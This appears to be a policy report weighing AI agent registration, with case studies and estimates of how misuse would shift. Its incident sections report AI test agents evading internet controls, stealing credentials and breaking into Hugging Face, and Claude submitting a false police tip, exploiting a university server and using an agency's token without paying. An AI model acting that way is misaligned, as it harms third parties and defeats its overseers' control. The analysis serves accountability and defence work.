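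### Copies, sub-agents and shared models

A SIM card is a single object with one number and often stays in the same phone for months, but an agent is software that its owner can copy in seconds. If the private key is stored with the agent, the copy has the key too, and a website can't tell from the signature which one sent a request.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between unique and partial identifiers. A unique identifier has a different value for every agent in a given setting. With a partial identifier, at least two agents share a value.

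A model hash, a short code computed from a model's trained parameters, is a partial identifier. If 10,000 people run agents on the same open-weight model, all those agents have the same hash, so an investigator can't tell from the hash who ran a particular agent. The hash doesn't reliably identify the model either, because a small change to the model produces a completely different hash.

Ramil and colleagues identify each agent by a unique code derived from a public key, which anyone can create without asking a central registrar. No two agents can share a code, but one person can create a thousand codes, and the paper assumes that attackers can do so at negligible cost. To make someone accountable, Ramil and colleagues add a signed credential that links the agent to its owner and limits what the agent may do and for how long. However, the owner may be identified only by an email address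 or another self-created code, in which case the credential proves the link without showing who the owner is.

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes making extra identities expensive by tying each one to a physical security chip whose key nobody can copy, so 1,000 of these identities would require 1,000 devices. This would deter people who earn very little per identity. But the SIMCARTEL service stockpiled SIM cards even though they are physical objects too. Drake's registry also accepts agents without a chip, at a lower level of trust, and doesn't require a human operator. It would therefore help websites recognise returning agents, but police might be able to trace an agent only as far as a device.

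Agents can also divide and combine. If a user asks a chatbot for a second answer and then continues from both answers, two agents share the same past. Chan and colleagues would give each a new identifier linked to the old one. An agent assembled from several others would also get its own identifier, linked to those of its parts. These links depend on the deployer noticing that agents have divided or combined. A user can break them by pasting an old conversation into a new chat, or by combining two companies' agents on their own computer, where neither company can see the result.

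Many agents exist for only a few seconds, so only logs may remain by the time a victim complains. A government could hardly register each agent in advance, since a company with a million customers who each start ten sessions a day would create 3.65 billion instances a year. A more practical register would list the companies and leave them to keep records of individual agents. Tracing an agent to a person would then depend on how long the company keeps those records. If it deletes its logs after 30 days and a victim notices the fraud after 60, the register would still identify the company, but the company would no longer have a record of which customer was responsible.

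### Keeping track of who delegated what

The trail gets longer when agents from different companies work together. The travel company's agent might ask another company's agent to compare fares, and that agent might ask a third to make the payment. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) says that existing permission systems mostly assume a single organisation and a small number of handoffs. *Identity Propagation Context for Multi-Hop Delegation in OAuth 2.0 Environments* (Sharma, 2026) proposes that each organisation check the previous signature and add its own before passing the request on. Cancelling the original permission would also cancel those derived from it.

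A trail like this depends on every company along it keeping usable records. If each company did so 90 percent of the time (an invented figure), the trail would have a 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, chance of surviving five handoffs and about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten. Those figures assume that failures are accidental. A fraudster could deliberately send his requests through a company that keeps no records, which would reduce the chance to close to zero.

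*Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) reports that there is still no standard record of which agent used whose credentials, for what, when and through which chain of delegation. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed an IETF session on forming a group to design one. It argues that current logs record separate parts of what happens but don't connect a user's intent with the permissions and actions that follow. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) adds that an agent's permissions can change during a task, for example when it delegates to a sub-agent, so a log has to record those changes as well as the starting permissions.

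The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on July 6, but it may still have considered the problem important, since other groups were already working on parts of it. In June, the group responsible for OAuth had taken on work on agents that act for users, and by July engineers had written several dozen drafts on agent identity or delegation. Another IETF group has adopted Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues' *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), which explains how to combine existing standards instead of inventing new ones.

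Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and drafts expire after six months, so their large number shows interest more than agreement. In a show of hands at a July session on how agents should communicate, participants favoured forming a working group by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38, according to Forkast. In the United States, NIST's February concept paper on agent identity drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

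### How agents identify themselves today

Most major agents don't give websites a reliable way to recognise them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025.

| Practice | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Sign requests cryptographically | 1 |
| Publish a stable name and internet addresses that websites can check | 7 |
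| Present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the one agent that signed its requests. The signature lets a website confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but an investigator would still need OpenAI's records to identify the customer using it.

Staufer and colleagues didn't test how the agents behaved, so undocumented practices may still exist. Published names and addresses are weaker evidence than signatures. Any program can copy the line of text that names an agent. Meunier and Major point out that it can be unclear who is using an address rented from a cloud company.

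Signing has probably spread since the index's cutoff date. Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, now signs requests by default, and several large network companies verify signatures, according to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*. Lumar still describes the practice as niche on the open web.

Some companies have reason not to identify their agents, because websites may block those they recognise. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant". The company behind Browser Use, another agent, advertises the agent's ability to get past systems that block bots.

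Websites can try to recognise agents without their cooperation. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a test site with small tasks, such as finding a button that appears only when the mouse passes over a panel. They recorded how six agents connected to the site, moved the mouse and typed. Claude and Gemini had almost identical network traffic but used the mouse and keyboard differently. With all the data, a simple classifier told the six agents, human visitors and older web crawlers apart every time. It was much less accurate after only three requests, when little behaviour had been recorded. *FP-Agent* (2026) applied a similar approach to seven browsing agents.

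The perfect score comes from one controlled site, and nobody in the test seems to have been trying to disguise an agent. A real operator could change some of the signals after learning which ones websites check. Even an accurate result is only a partial identifier in Ramil and colleagues' sense, because an airline could learn from it that Claude is buying the ticket but not which of Claude's many users asked for it.

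## Which agent incidents would registration have prevented or solved?

Of four well-documented incidents from 2025 and 2026, registration might have prevented only the least harmful, a false tip that an AI agent sent to police in Philadelphia. It could also have helped Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, learn up to a week sooner whose agents had broken into its systems. It would probably have made little difference to a hacking campaign linked to the Chinese state or to the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

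The Philadelphia tip and the Hugging Face break-in were accidents, meaning the companies running the agents didn't intend the harm. The hacking campaign was deliberate misuse. The Binance theft involved hijacking, in which an outsider takes control of someone else's AI tool.

None of the proposals in Estonia, the United States or China would clearly have covered these agents, so it is more informative to assume a stricter rule. Under that rule, everyone who runs agents must register, and their software must add a signed identifier to each request an agent sends.

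### How Hugging Face found out who had attacked it

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had tried to keep the agents off the internet, but they got around the controls and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They were looking for material that would help them pass the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. By July 16 it knew that AI agents were responsible and had told law enforcement, but it didn't know which model they used, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI got in touch a day later, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to July 16.)

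On July 19 an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. It also told OpenAI that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI (2026) announced this on July 21.

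Hugging Face learned who was responsible partly by luck, a week after the break-in ended. With a registered identifier in its records, it could have called OpenAI as soon as it detected the intrusion. The server's name was a clue, but an attacker can easily use somebody else's name. A valid signature would have been much better evidence, provided the agents hadn't stolen the key from another company.

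An earlier call might have prevented some later harm. On July 19, agents in another test took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems, partly by reusing stolen material that earlier agents had left behind. This would probably not have happened if OpenAI had stopped its hacking tests on July 14.

However, the identifier might well have been missing. The obvious place to add one is the software that controls an agent's access to the internet, and these agents had found a way around it. They also used the credentials of real Hugging Face users and sent some of their traffic through other services, so much of what Hugging Face saw would have pointed to them instead. Turning away agents without identifiers wouldn't have helped much, because many honest developers use Hugging Face through ordinary scripts, and the agents could have passed for such scripts.

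OpenAI also had warnings, and it knew exactly whose agents were involved, but knowing this didn't prevent the break-in. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside its research systems. Staff traced the activity to agents in a hacking test but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5 they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server, so they shut it down and fixed the flaws they knew about. The tests resumed on July 7, and the agents were on the internet by the next day.

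About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between July 7 and 13, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). A separate identifier for each agent would have helped OpenAI reconstruct events, but Hugging Face needed only the company's name.

### The Philadelphia tip and Claude's other accidents

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip claiming it might have seen someone near the scene. It left the name and contact fields empty. Its instructions ruled out logging in or entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

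The tip did little damage because the site flagged it as spam, and it never reached the police centre that would have vetted it. But nobody noticed it for a long time. Anthropic found it on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police learned of the tip only from Anthropic's call and then found it in their records, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

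An identifier could have shortened the first 72 days of the 81-day delay, but only if the police website had used it. A label saying "Anthropic" on a message in a spam folder would have gone unread. If the site had automatically notified the operator of any agent that submitted a tip, Anthropic could have found out the next day, and if it had refused tips from agents, there would have been no false tip. An identifier couldn't have shortened the last nine days, when Anthropic already knew about the tip and was still reviewing it.

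A tip line has to accept anonymous visitors, because some witnesses won't come forward otherwise, so it could turn away only the agents that identify themselves. That would have worked here, since Anthropic would presumably have followed the rule and included an identifier. Someone who wanted to mislead the police would leave it off.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip as one of several kinds of unintended action, all with minimal impact. In one case, Claude exploited a flaw in a university's server to run commands on it. In another, it used an access token from a state agency's dashboard to query a database without paying the fee. Identifiers would have put Anthropic's name in these organisations' logs, but they probably wouldn't have stopped Claude, because an organisation that leaves a working token on a public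 dashboard is unlikely to check agents' signatures.

Victims may not look at their logs either. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic contacted two of them, and neither had noticed (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The search missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Identifiers would have made it easier for these victims to trace the intruder, but only once they knew about the break-in.

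One of the three break-ins also involved a phone check of the kind that SIM registration is supposed to strengthen. Claude needed an email address to publish a piece of software that it believed was part of a simulation, and the email provider required a phone number. Claude looked for a free number, then tried and failed to get money to buy one. It eventually found an email provider that didn't require a number. The phone check worked at the first provider, but it only moved the misuse to another. The harmful software was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

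### The hacking campaign run with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the attackers.

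It is unclear whom a register would have listed, because Anthropic's servers ran the model but the attackers ran the agent software and chose the targets. If the attackers had been required to register, they would presumably have lied, as they did when they told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity company and were testing its clients' defences. Even a strict identity check might not have exposed them, because a state can supply a real person or company to register.

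The victims would probably not have seen an identifier, because Claude directed ordinary hacking tools, and the tools' requests would have carried one only if the attackers had added it.

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of how the accounts were using Claude. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the attack, banned the accounts it found and notified victims. It could do this without knowing the attackers' names. Verified names might have helped it recognise the same people if they came back, but a well-funded group could return under new names.

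### The Binance theft

The Binance theft took place on October 29, 2026, after a months-long intrusion. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the attackers used a tampered download for developers, a fake recruitment process and Binance's own AI tools to reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) gives a similar account.

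A rule about agents that deal with outside websites might not cover an internal tool. If it did, the tool would have been registered to Binance, and its identifier would have been genuine throughout the attack. Other systems at Binance might even have trusted it more as a result. To stop a hijacked tool, a company has to check whether the tool is authorised to take each action. Binance hasn't published enough detail to show whether tighter permissions would have stopped the attack.

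Investigators attributed the theft very quickly without any agent register. TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, linked it to the North Korean state group TraderTraitor on October 30, and the FBI named the same group a day later, according to Stone (2026), in *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance*. Identifying the culprits is of limited use when they work for a government that won't hand them over.

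The FBI also published the cryptocurrency addresses holding the stolen money and urged exchanges to block them (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). An exchange can block an address without knowing who owns it, so blocking gives some of the benefit of revocation without a register of people. But the thieves were already moving the money through thousands of seemingly automated transactions. As with phone numbers and company names, blocking an address achieves little if the offender can easily get another.

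### Whose accounts are behind deliberate misuse?

Most of what we know about deliberate misuse comes from the AI companies' own reports, which suggest determined offenders have little trouble getting accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, so banning any one of them made little difference. The copying breached Anthropic's terms and was not a typical crime, but a fraudster could get accounts the same way. The service police shut down in Operation SIMCARTEL sold the phone verifications that many false accounts need.

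Other offenders use somebody else's account. Google's threat intelligence group reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, a hacking service advertised as having its own private AI, actually ran on commercial products, including Google's Gemini. It also warned that criminals need access keys to use such models on a large scale, which makes companies with big AI accounts a target for theft. An identifier based on a stolen key would lead investigators to the company it was stolen from.

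Registration might help against careless offenders, much as a SIM register helps police find a man who sends threats from his own phone. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes one such offender, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later returned and asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools.

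These reports can't show how common each kind of offender is. A company sees only misuse on its own service, and careless users are easier to catch, so the reports probably make offenders look more careless than they are. People who run open-weight models on their own computers don't appear in the reports. Hugging Face thought its attacker might be one of them. Its investigators had also switched to an open-weight model, after commercial models refused to process records of the attack, and no AI company would have seen that work either.

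### Do identifiers help most with accidents?

Identifiers would probably help most with accidents, because a company that means no harm has little reason to hide its agents. They would probably help least against deliberate offenders, who can omit identifiers, and hijackers, who can use someone else's.

| Incident | Would the agent have been registered? | Would the victim have seen the identifier? | Would that have stopped the harm? | Would it have sped up detection or attribution? |
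|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes, to OpenAI | Perhaps on a few requests | No | Attribution, by up to a week |
| Philadelphia tip | Yes, to Anthropic | Yes, if the site checked for one | Only if the site refused agents | Detection, by up to ten weeks |
| Claude's other actions on websites | Yes, to Anthropic | Only if someone read the logs | Probably not | Possibly |
| Claude Code campaign | Perhaps, under a false name | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
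| Binance theft | Perhaps, to Binance | Yes, but it would have looked legitimate | No | Hardly, since the FBI named the group in two days |

The Philadelphia tip, the Claude Code campaign and the Binance theft fit this expectation fairly well, but the Hugging Face break-in doesn't. OpenAI is the sort of company that would register, and it didn't intend the attack, but its agents avoided the company's controls and used other people's credentials, much as deliberate attackers would. An honest operator's identifier is only useful if the agent can't get around the software that adds it. As agents become better at hacking, more accidents may look like this one.

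The Claude Code campaign is also a partial exception. An identifier would have done little for its victims, but the attackers used a service whose provider could monitor them and close their accounts. So a provider can limit deliberate misuse even when the names on the accounts are false.

Anthropic's cases came to light because the company searched its own records and told the victims. Other companies may be less forthcoming. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a report in The Verge, Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May 2026, and Google didn't disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says the model stopped each time. A victim that noticed an intrusion and had a registered identifier in its logs could find out who was responsible without waiting for the operator to admit it.

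## Where would misuse move if AI agents had to be registered?

Most misuse would probably move to accounts in other people's names or to open-weight models that offenders run themselves. Some offenders would pass their agents off as human visitors or use an AI service in a country without the rule. All four options already exist, and none is very expensive. Registration could still noticeably reduce bulk spam, but it might do little about fraud and could make skilled hacking slightly worse.

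No country yet requires every AI agent to carry an identifier, so the evidence is indirect. It comes mostly from how people already get around AI companies' access rules.

### Open-weight models run privately

Someone who runs an open-weight model doesn't need an account with an AI company. The main drawback is that the model is somewhat out of date. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. AI companies may have reached those scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

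Other estimates are a little longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, so public scores may overstate how capable open-weight models are.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is also longer for hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested two open-weight models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, the better model, GLM-5.2, matched the best closed models released four months before it. On a 32-step attack that might take a human expert 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. The institute had measured a gap of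 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index and put GLM-5.2's successor six to seven months behind.

Using an open model that is a few months behind the best closed ones makes little difference to someone writing scam messages. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) finds that closed models have an advantage on tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours, but that both open and closed models can handle shorter ones. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but few people would dispute that these models can write a convincing fake text message from a bank.

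The largest models are too big for a home computer. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte per parameter it would need roughly 550 gigabytes of memory, over 30 times as much as a typical laptop has. An offender who wanted to use it would probably have to rent servers from a company that could ask who he is. Smaller open-weight models run on ordinary computers and are good enough for spam.

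An offender who leaves a commercial service also escapes its monitoring. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse and close accounts, but AISI points out that developers permanently lose these options once they publish a model's weights. The safety organisation SaferAI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic could shut down the Claude Code hacking campaign because the attackers were using its servers. It would have had no accounts to close if registration had driven them to run a model themselves.

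### Agents that pass as people

An offender can also leave out the identifier and let websites assume that his agent is a person. Ordinary bot detection often misses this. Choudhary (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, tested two detectors that sort visitors into humans and bots, which mistook 35 and 39 percent of AI agents for humans. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six agents to test sites with common anti-bot defences, and some agents got past every defence. In *FP-Agent*, Cloudflare's widely used bot detection caught one of seven agents.

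All three studies also found that better detection is possible. Choudhary's detectors stopped confusing agents with people once they had a separate category for agents. Fayolle and colleagues could tell all six agents from humans by the technical traces left by their connections and browsers, and features meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to spot. The *FP-Agent* classifier used typing, scrolling and mouse movements as well as browser data, and its best version made no mistakes.

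Detecting agents would be harder on real websites. The human visits in Fayolle and colleagues' study came from only two laptops. *FP-Agent* recruited 56 students and kept about 109 of their sessions for testing. A detector that makes no mistakes in 109 sessions could still have a true error rate of nearly 3 percent. On a site with a million human visitors a day, it would then wrongly challenge almost 30,000 of them. The agents in these studies were also commercial or open-source products with their usual settings or built-in disguises. Choudhary notes that the telltale signs come from the software that controls the browser, not from the AI's reasoning, so an operator who changed that software might remove them.

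An undeclared agent hardly stands out today, since most major agents don't identify themselves by default. A universal rule would make detection more useful. If every legitimate agent carried an identifier, a website could refuse any agent it caught without one and not worry about turning away a customer's shopping assistant. Offenders would then have to disguise their agents well, which takes more effort than leaving them undeclared.

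### Accounts in other people's names

The best evidence on false AI accounts comes from a dispute over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic accuses Chinese competitors of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges to the three companies it accused in February. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. By September, it attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to a news report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

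Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check its counts. But a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI describes the same practice. It names six firms and says they use resellers to get around regional restrictions and "undermine traceability".

The number of exchanges per account matters more than the number of accounts. At the September report's peak, each account made about 850 exchanges a day. If an offender pays $30 for somebody else's verified identity and the account lasts one such day, the identity adds about 3.5 cents to the cost of each exchange. If the account lasts a month at that rate, the identity adds about a tenth of a cent. Vendors of online accounts spread the cost of a SIM card the same way.

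Thirty dollars is a plausible price for a straw registration. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* mentions a black market where iris scans taken for a different identity scheme sold for less. Since April 2026, Anthropic has required some users to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie, a stricter check than many countries require for a SIM card. Qian reports that resellers have responded partly with another form of straw registration, recruiting people in poorer countries to complete the check in person.

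Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describe resellers of AI access who advertise openly and forward customers' requests through accounts registered abroad. The AI company sees the reseller's account and internet address, and a register would contain the name of whoever opened that account.

This market doesn't prove that strict checks fail. Anthropic checks only selected users, so many resellers may never have had to take the selfie, and Qian relied partly on informal conversations. The customers are mostly students, programmers and hobbyists who want a product that isn't sold in China. But their demand keeps the resellers in business, and criminals can buy from the same resellers. A registration rule that shut out many honest people, as some SIM rules did, could create a similar market elsewhere.

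Criminals can avoid registration by stealing an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Okta, an identity-management company, warns in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that stolen accounts make such attacks far harder to trace.

### Services in countries without the rule

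An agent can usually use a server abroad as easily as one at home, and American export controls show how this can weaken a rule that applies unevenly. The controls covered mainland China but not Singapore, so OpenAI and Google could legally supply AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both confirmed in July 2026 that they were doing so, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese report that cites the Financial Times. These companies are large and were not hiding, so a small group of fraudsters could presumably do the same more easily.

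Foreign services can also be cheaper. In the British institute's tests, a long hacking run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the prices its Chinese developer DeepSeek charges. V4-Pro got less far, but that wouldn't matter to someone sending spam.

AI companies can narrow such gaps voluntarily. Qian reports that since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve any business more than half owned by companies based in countries it doesn't support, wherever the business operates. A government could also require websites within its borders to refuse unregistered agents from anywhere. Moving an agent abroad would then help only if the website failed to recognise it as an agent. But the government would have to decide which foreign registers to accept, and offenders would use the laxest of them.

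### How agents compare with SIM cards

Displacement looks easier for agents than for phones in some respects and harder in others.

| | SIM card | AI agent | Displacement is probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making another | Someone has to get and register each card | A copy of the software costs almost nothing | Easier for agents |
| Getting connected | A licensed operator must activate it | Any internet connection will do | Easier for agents |
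| Using a foreign substitute | Someone has to obtain a card from abroad | The service is available immediately | Easier for agents |
| Equipment | A cheap phone | Rented servers for the largest models | Harder for agents, if they need such a model |
| Reaching a victim | The card can call almost anyone | The agent often needs an account, mailbox or phone number | Harder for agents |
| Collecting money | The fraudster needs a bank account or similar | The same | No different |

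The most important difference is probably the lack of a licensed operator, which leaves websites and other services to turn unregistered agents away. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that a service used only by agents could demand an identifier from each one. But most services also deal with people and ordinary programs, which have no such identifiers, so they would first have to work out which visitors are agents.

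Few agents can do much harm using only an internet connection. An agent that makes scam calls needs phone numbers, one that posts fake reviews needs accounts on a large platform, and one that buys things needs a way to pay. Banks, phone companies, cloud companies and platforms can all refuse to serve an agent, even if it runs on a private computer.

Many of these businesses already check identities, though, so it's unclear how much an agent register would add. A bank fooled by a borrowed identity won't learn much from an agent code registered in the same name. The register would help more where checks are weak, such as on websites that accept any working phone number.

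Hackers are the main exception. Someone breaking into a company's server doesn't ask for an account there, so a rule to refuse unregistered agents does little to stop an agent that can get in anyway.

### Would a weaker model or a costlier account reduce misuse?

Supporters of registration can accept everything above and still expect misuse to fall. An offender with a weaker model will fail more often, and one who has to pay more for accounts will make fewer attempts. Some people will give up because the alternatives are too much trouble. Research on physical crime prevention also found that displacement is usually smaller than the gains. Anyone who assumes that all misuse would move is probably wrong.

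The argument for delaying misuse is most convincing for hacking, because companies with access to the best models could use a delay of four to seven months to find and fix weaknesses before attackers with open-weight models learned to exploit them. Open-weight models will improve, but so will the defenders' models, so this advantage could last.

An older model is still dangerous when defenders are slow. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000. In its September report, Anthropic found no hackers misusing its strongest models. The attackers it caught had used weaker ones. Some still broke into many organisations, so denying them the strongest models would not have stopped them.

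Access through a reseller can be cheaper than a legitimate account, which weakens the argument about cost. Qian found resellers charging 70 to 90 percent less than official prices. They keep prices low by collecting free trial credits, splitting one subscription among several customers and perhaps selling records of what customers typed. Some also deliver a cheaper model than the one they advertise. In an audit Qian cites, a resold model advertised as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent on a medical test, compared with 84 percent for Gemini 2.5 through the official service.

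An offender who buys from a reseller may get an unreliable model and leave a record of his plans with a stranger. That could deter a hacker who needs precision and secrecy. A weaker model is unlikely to deter a fraudster, because he can check whether a scam message reads well before he sends it. A $30 identity is also unlikely to deter him, given that the SIMCARTEL victims lost roughly $1,500 each.

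### Three illustrative estimates

The net reduction formula, r × (1 − s × h), can show how much these differences matter. The share of misuse that leaves the AI services covered by the rule is r, and, as before, s is how much of it reappears elsewhere and h is how harmful it is there. The reduction is measured against the harm done through covered services, which excludes harm done by people who already run their own models.

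Every number in the table is an assumption, chosen to be plausible given the evidence above. The results are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Misuse | Case | r | s | h | Net reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk spam | Low | 30% | 90% | 1.0 | 3% |
| Bulk spam | High | 60% | 50% | 0.9 | 33% |
| Consumer fraud | Low | 15% | 90% | 1.1 | about 0% |
| Consumer fraud | High | 40% | 60% | 0.9 | about 18% |
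| Skilled hacking | Low | 10% | 95% | 1.2 | about −1% (harm rises) |
| Skilled hacking | High | 30% | 70% | 0.7 | about 15% |

Spam has the highest r because it earns so little per account that even a small extra cost matters. In the high case, half of the spammers who leave stop spamming, mainly because platforms have become good at refusing undeclared agents. In the low case, platforms hardly check, and nearly all of those who leave keep spamming with a small open-weight model.

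Fraudsters can afford borrowed identities, so most of them stay on the AI services they already use. The low case also assumes that those who leave do 10 percent more harm per offence, because no AI company is watching for scams. This extra harm cancels almost all the benefit of registration. In the high case, identity checks catch more straw registrations, and four in ten of the fraudsters who leave don't find a substitute worth using.

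For hacking, the two cases differ mostly in h. A weaker model should make each attack less harmful, but losing the AI company's monitoring should make it more harmful, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. If the weaker model matters more, harm falls by about 15 percent. If the loss of monitoring matters more, harm rises, but only slightly, because so few hackers leave in that case. With the same s and h, an r of 50 percent would increase harm by 7 percent.

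Stricter registration by itself does little in the low cases. Doubling r for consumer fraud from 15 to 30 percent raises the net reduction from 0.15 percent to 0.3 percent. Cutting s from 90 to 70 percent instead raises it to more than 3 percent. A government in that position would gain much more from making the alternatives less useful than from checking registrants' identities more carefully. It could, for example, help websites recognise undeclared agents.

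## Which registration designs would do the most good at the least cost?

Requiring proof of identity only for risky actions, such as moving large sums or messaging thousands of people, would probably do the most good at the least cost. A short register of the companies that offer agents would be a cheap addition. Registering every agent would burden many more honest people and catch few extra criminals. Voluntary registration would mainly help businesses that want others to trust their agents. Nobody has published results from a working agent register, so this ranking is based on how similar rules worked for phones and websites.

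| Design | Misuse it reaches | Who is shut out | Data it creates | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register every agent | Accidents and careless offenders | Anyone without accepted identification | A name behind every agent | Every service that deals with agents |
| Register companies only | Faults in commercial agents | Some small and foreign firms | A list of companies, which keep their customers' names | A regulator and the companies' business partners |
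| Identity for risky actions | Payment fraud, false filings and bulk messages, even from privately run models | People without accepted identification, but only for those actions | Names linked to sensitive actions | Banks, public offices and messaging companies |
| Voluntary, with legal protection | Mistakes and broken contracts | Nobody by law, but large customers may insist on it | Details of members, bonds and claims | Courts, insurers and customers |

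### Tying every agent to a legal person

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering every agent that does anything of consequence and tying it to a human or organisation that a court can hold responsible. That human or organisation would sign a mandate setting out what the agent may do. Software would check each important action against the mandate beforehand and refer anything outside it to the signatory. Each copy of an agent would get its own entry and have no more authority than the original.

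Anyone could look up an agent on the register, but only the registrar would hold the name of the person responsible for it, which it could release as the law allowed. Companies would refuse unregistered agents, much as a bank turns away a customer who won't show identification. They could do this without waiting for a law, and each company that did would give people who run agents more reason to register them.

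Blycha and colleagues accept that the benefits would be largely confined to registered agents. They argue that an agent refused everywhere would struggle to pay for servers or sell its work, but this applies only to agents that have to buy what they need rather than steal it. They cite an Anthropic experiment in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines in a network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the break-in trivially easy, but a register wouldn't have prevented it.

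The named person could also be a straw registrant paid to sign. Agents are also hard to count. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that a "single" agent is often several instances running on different models.

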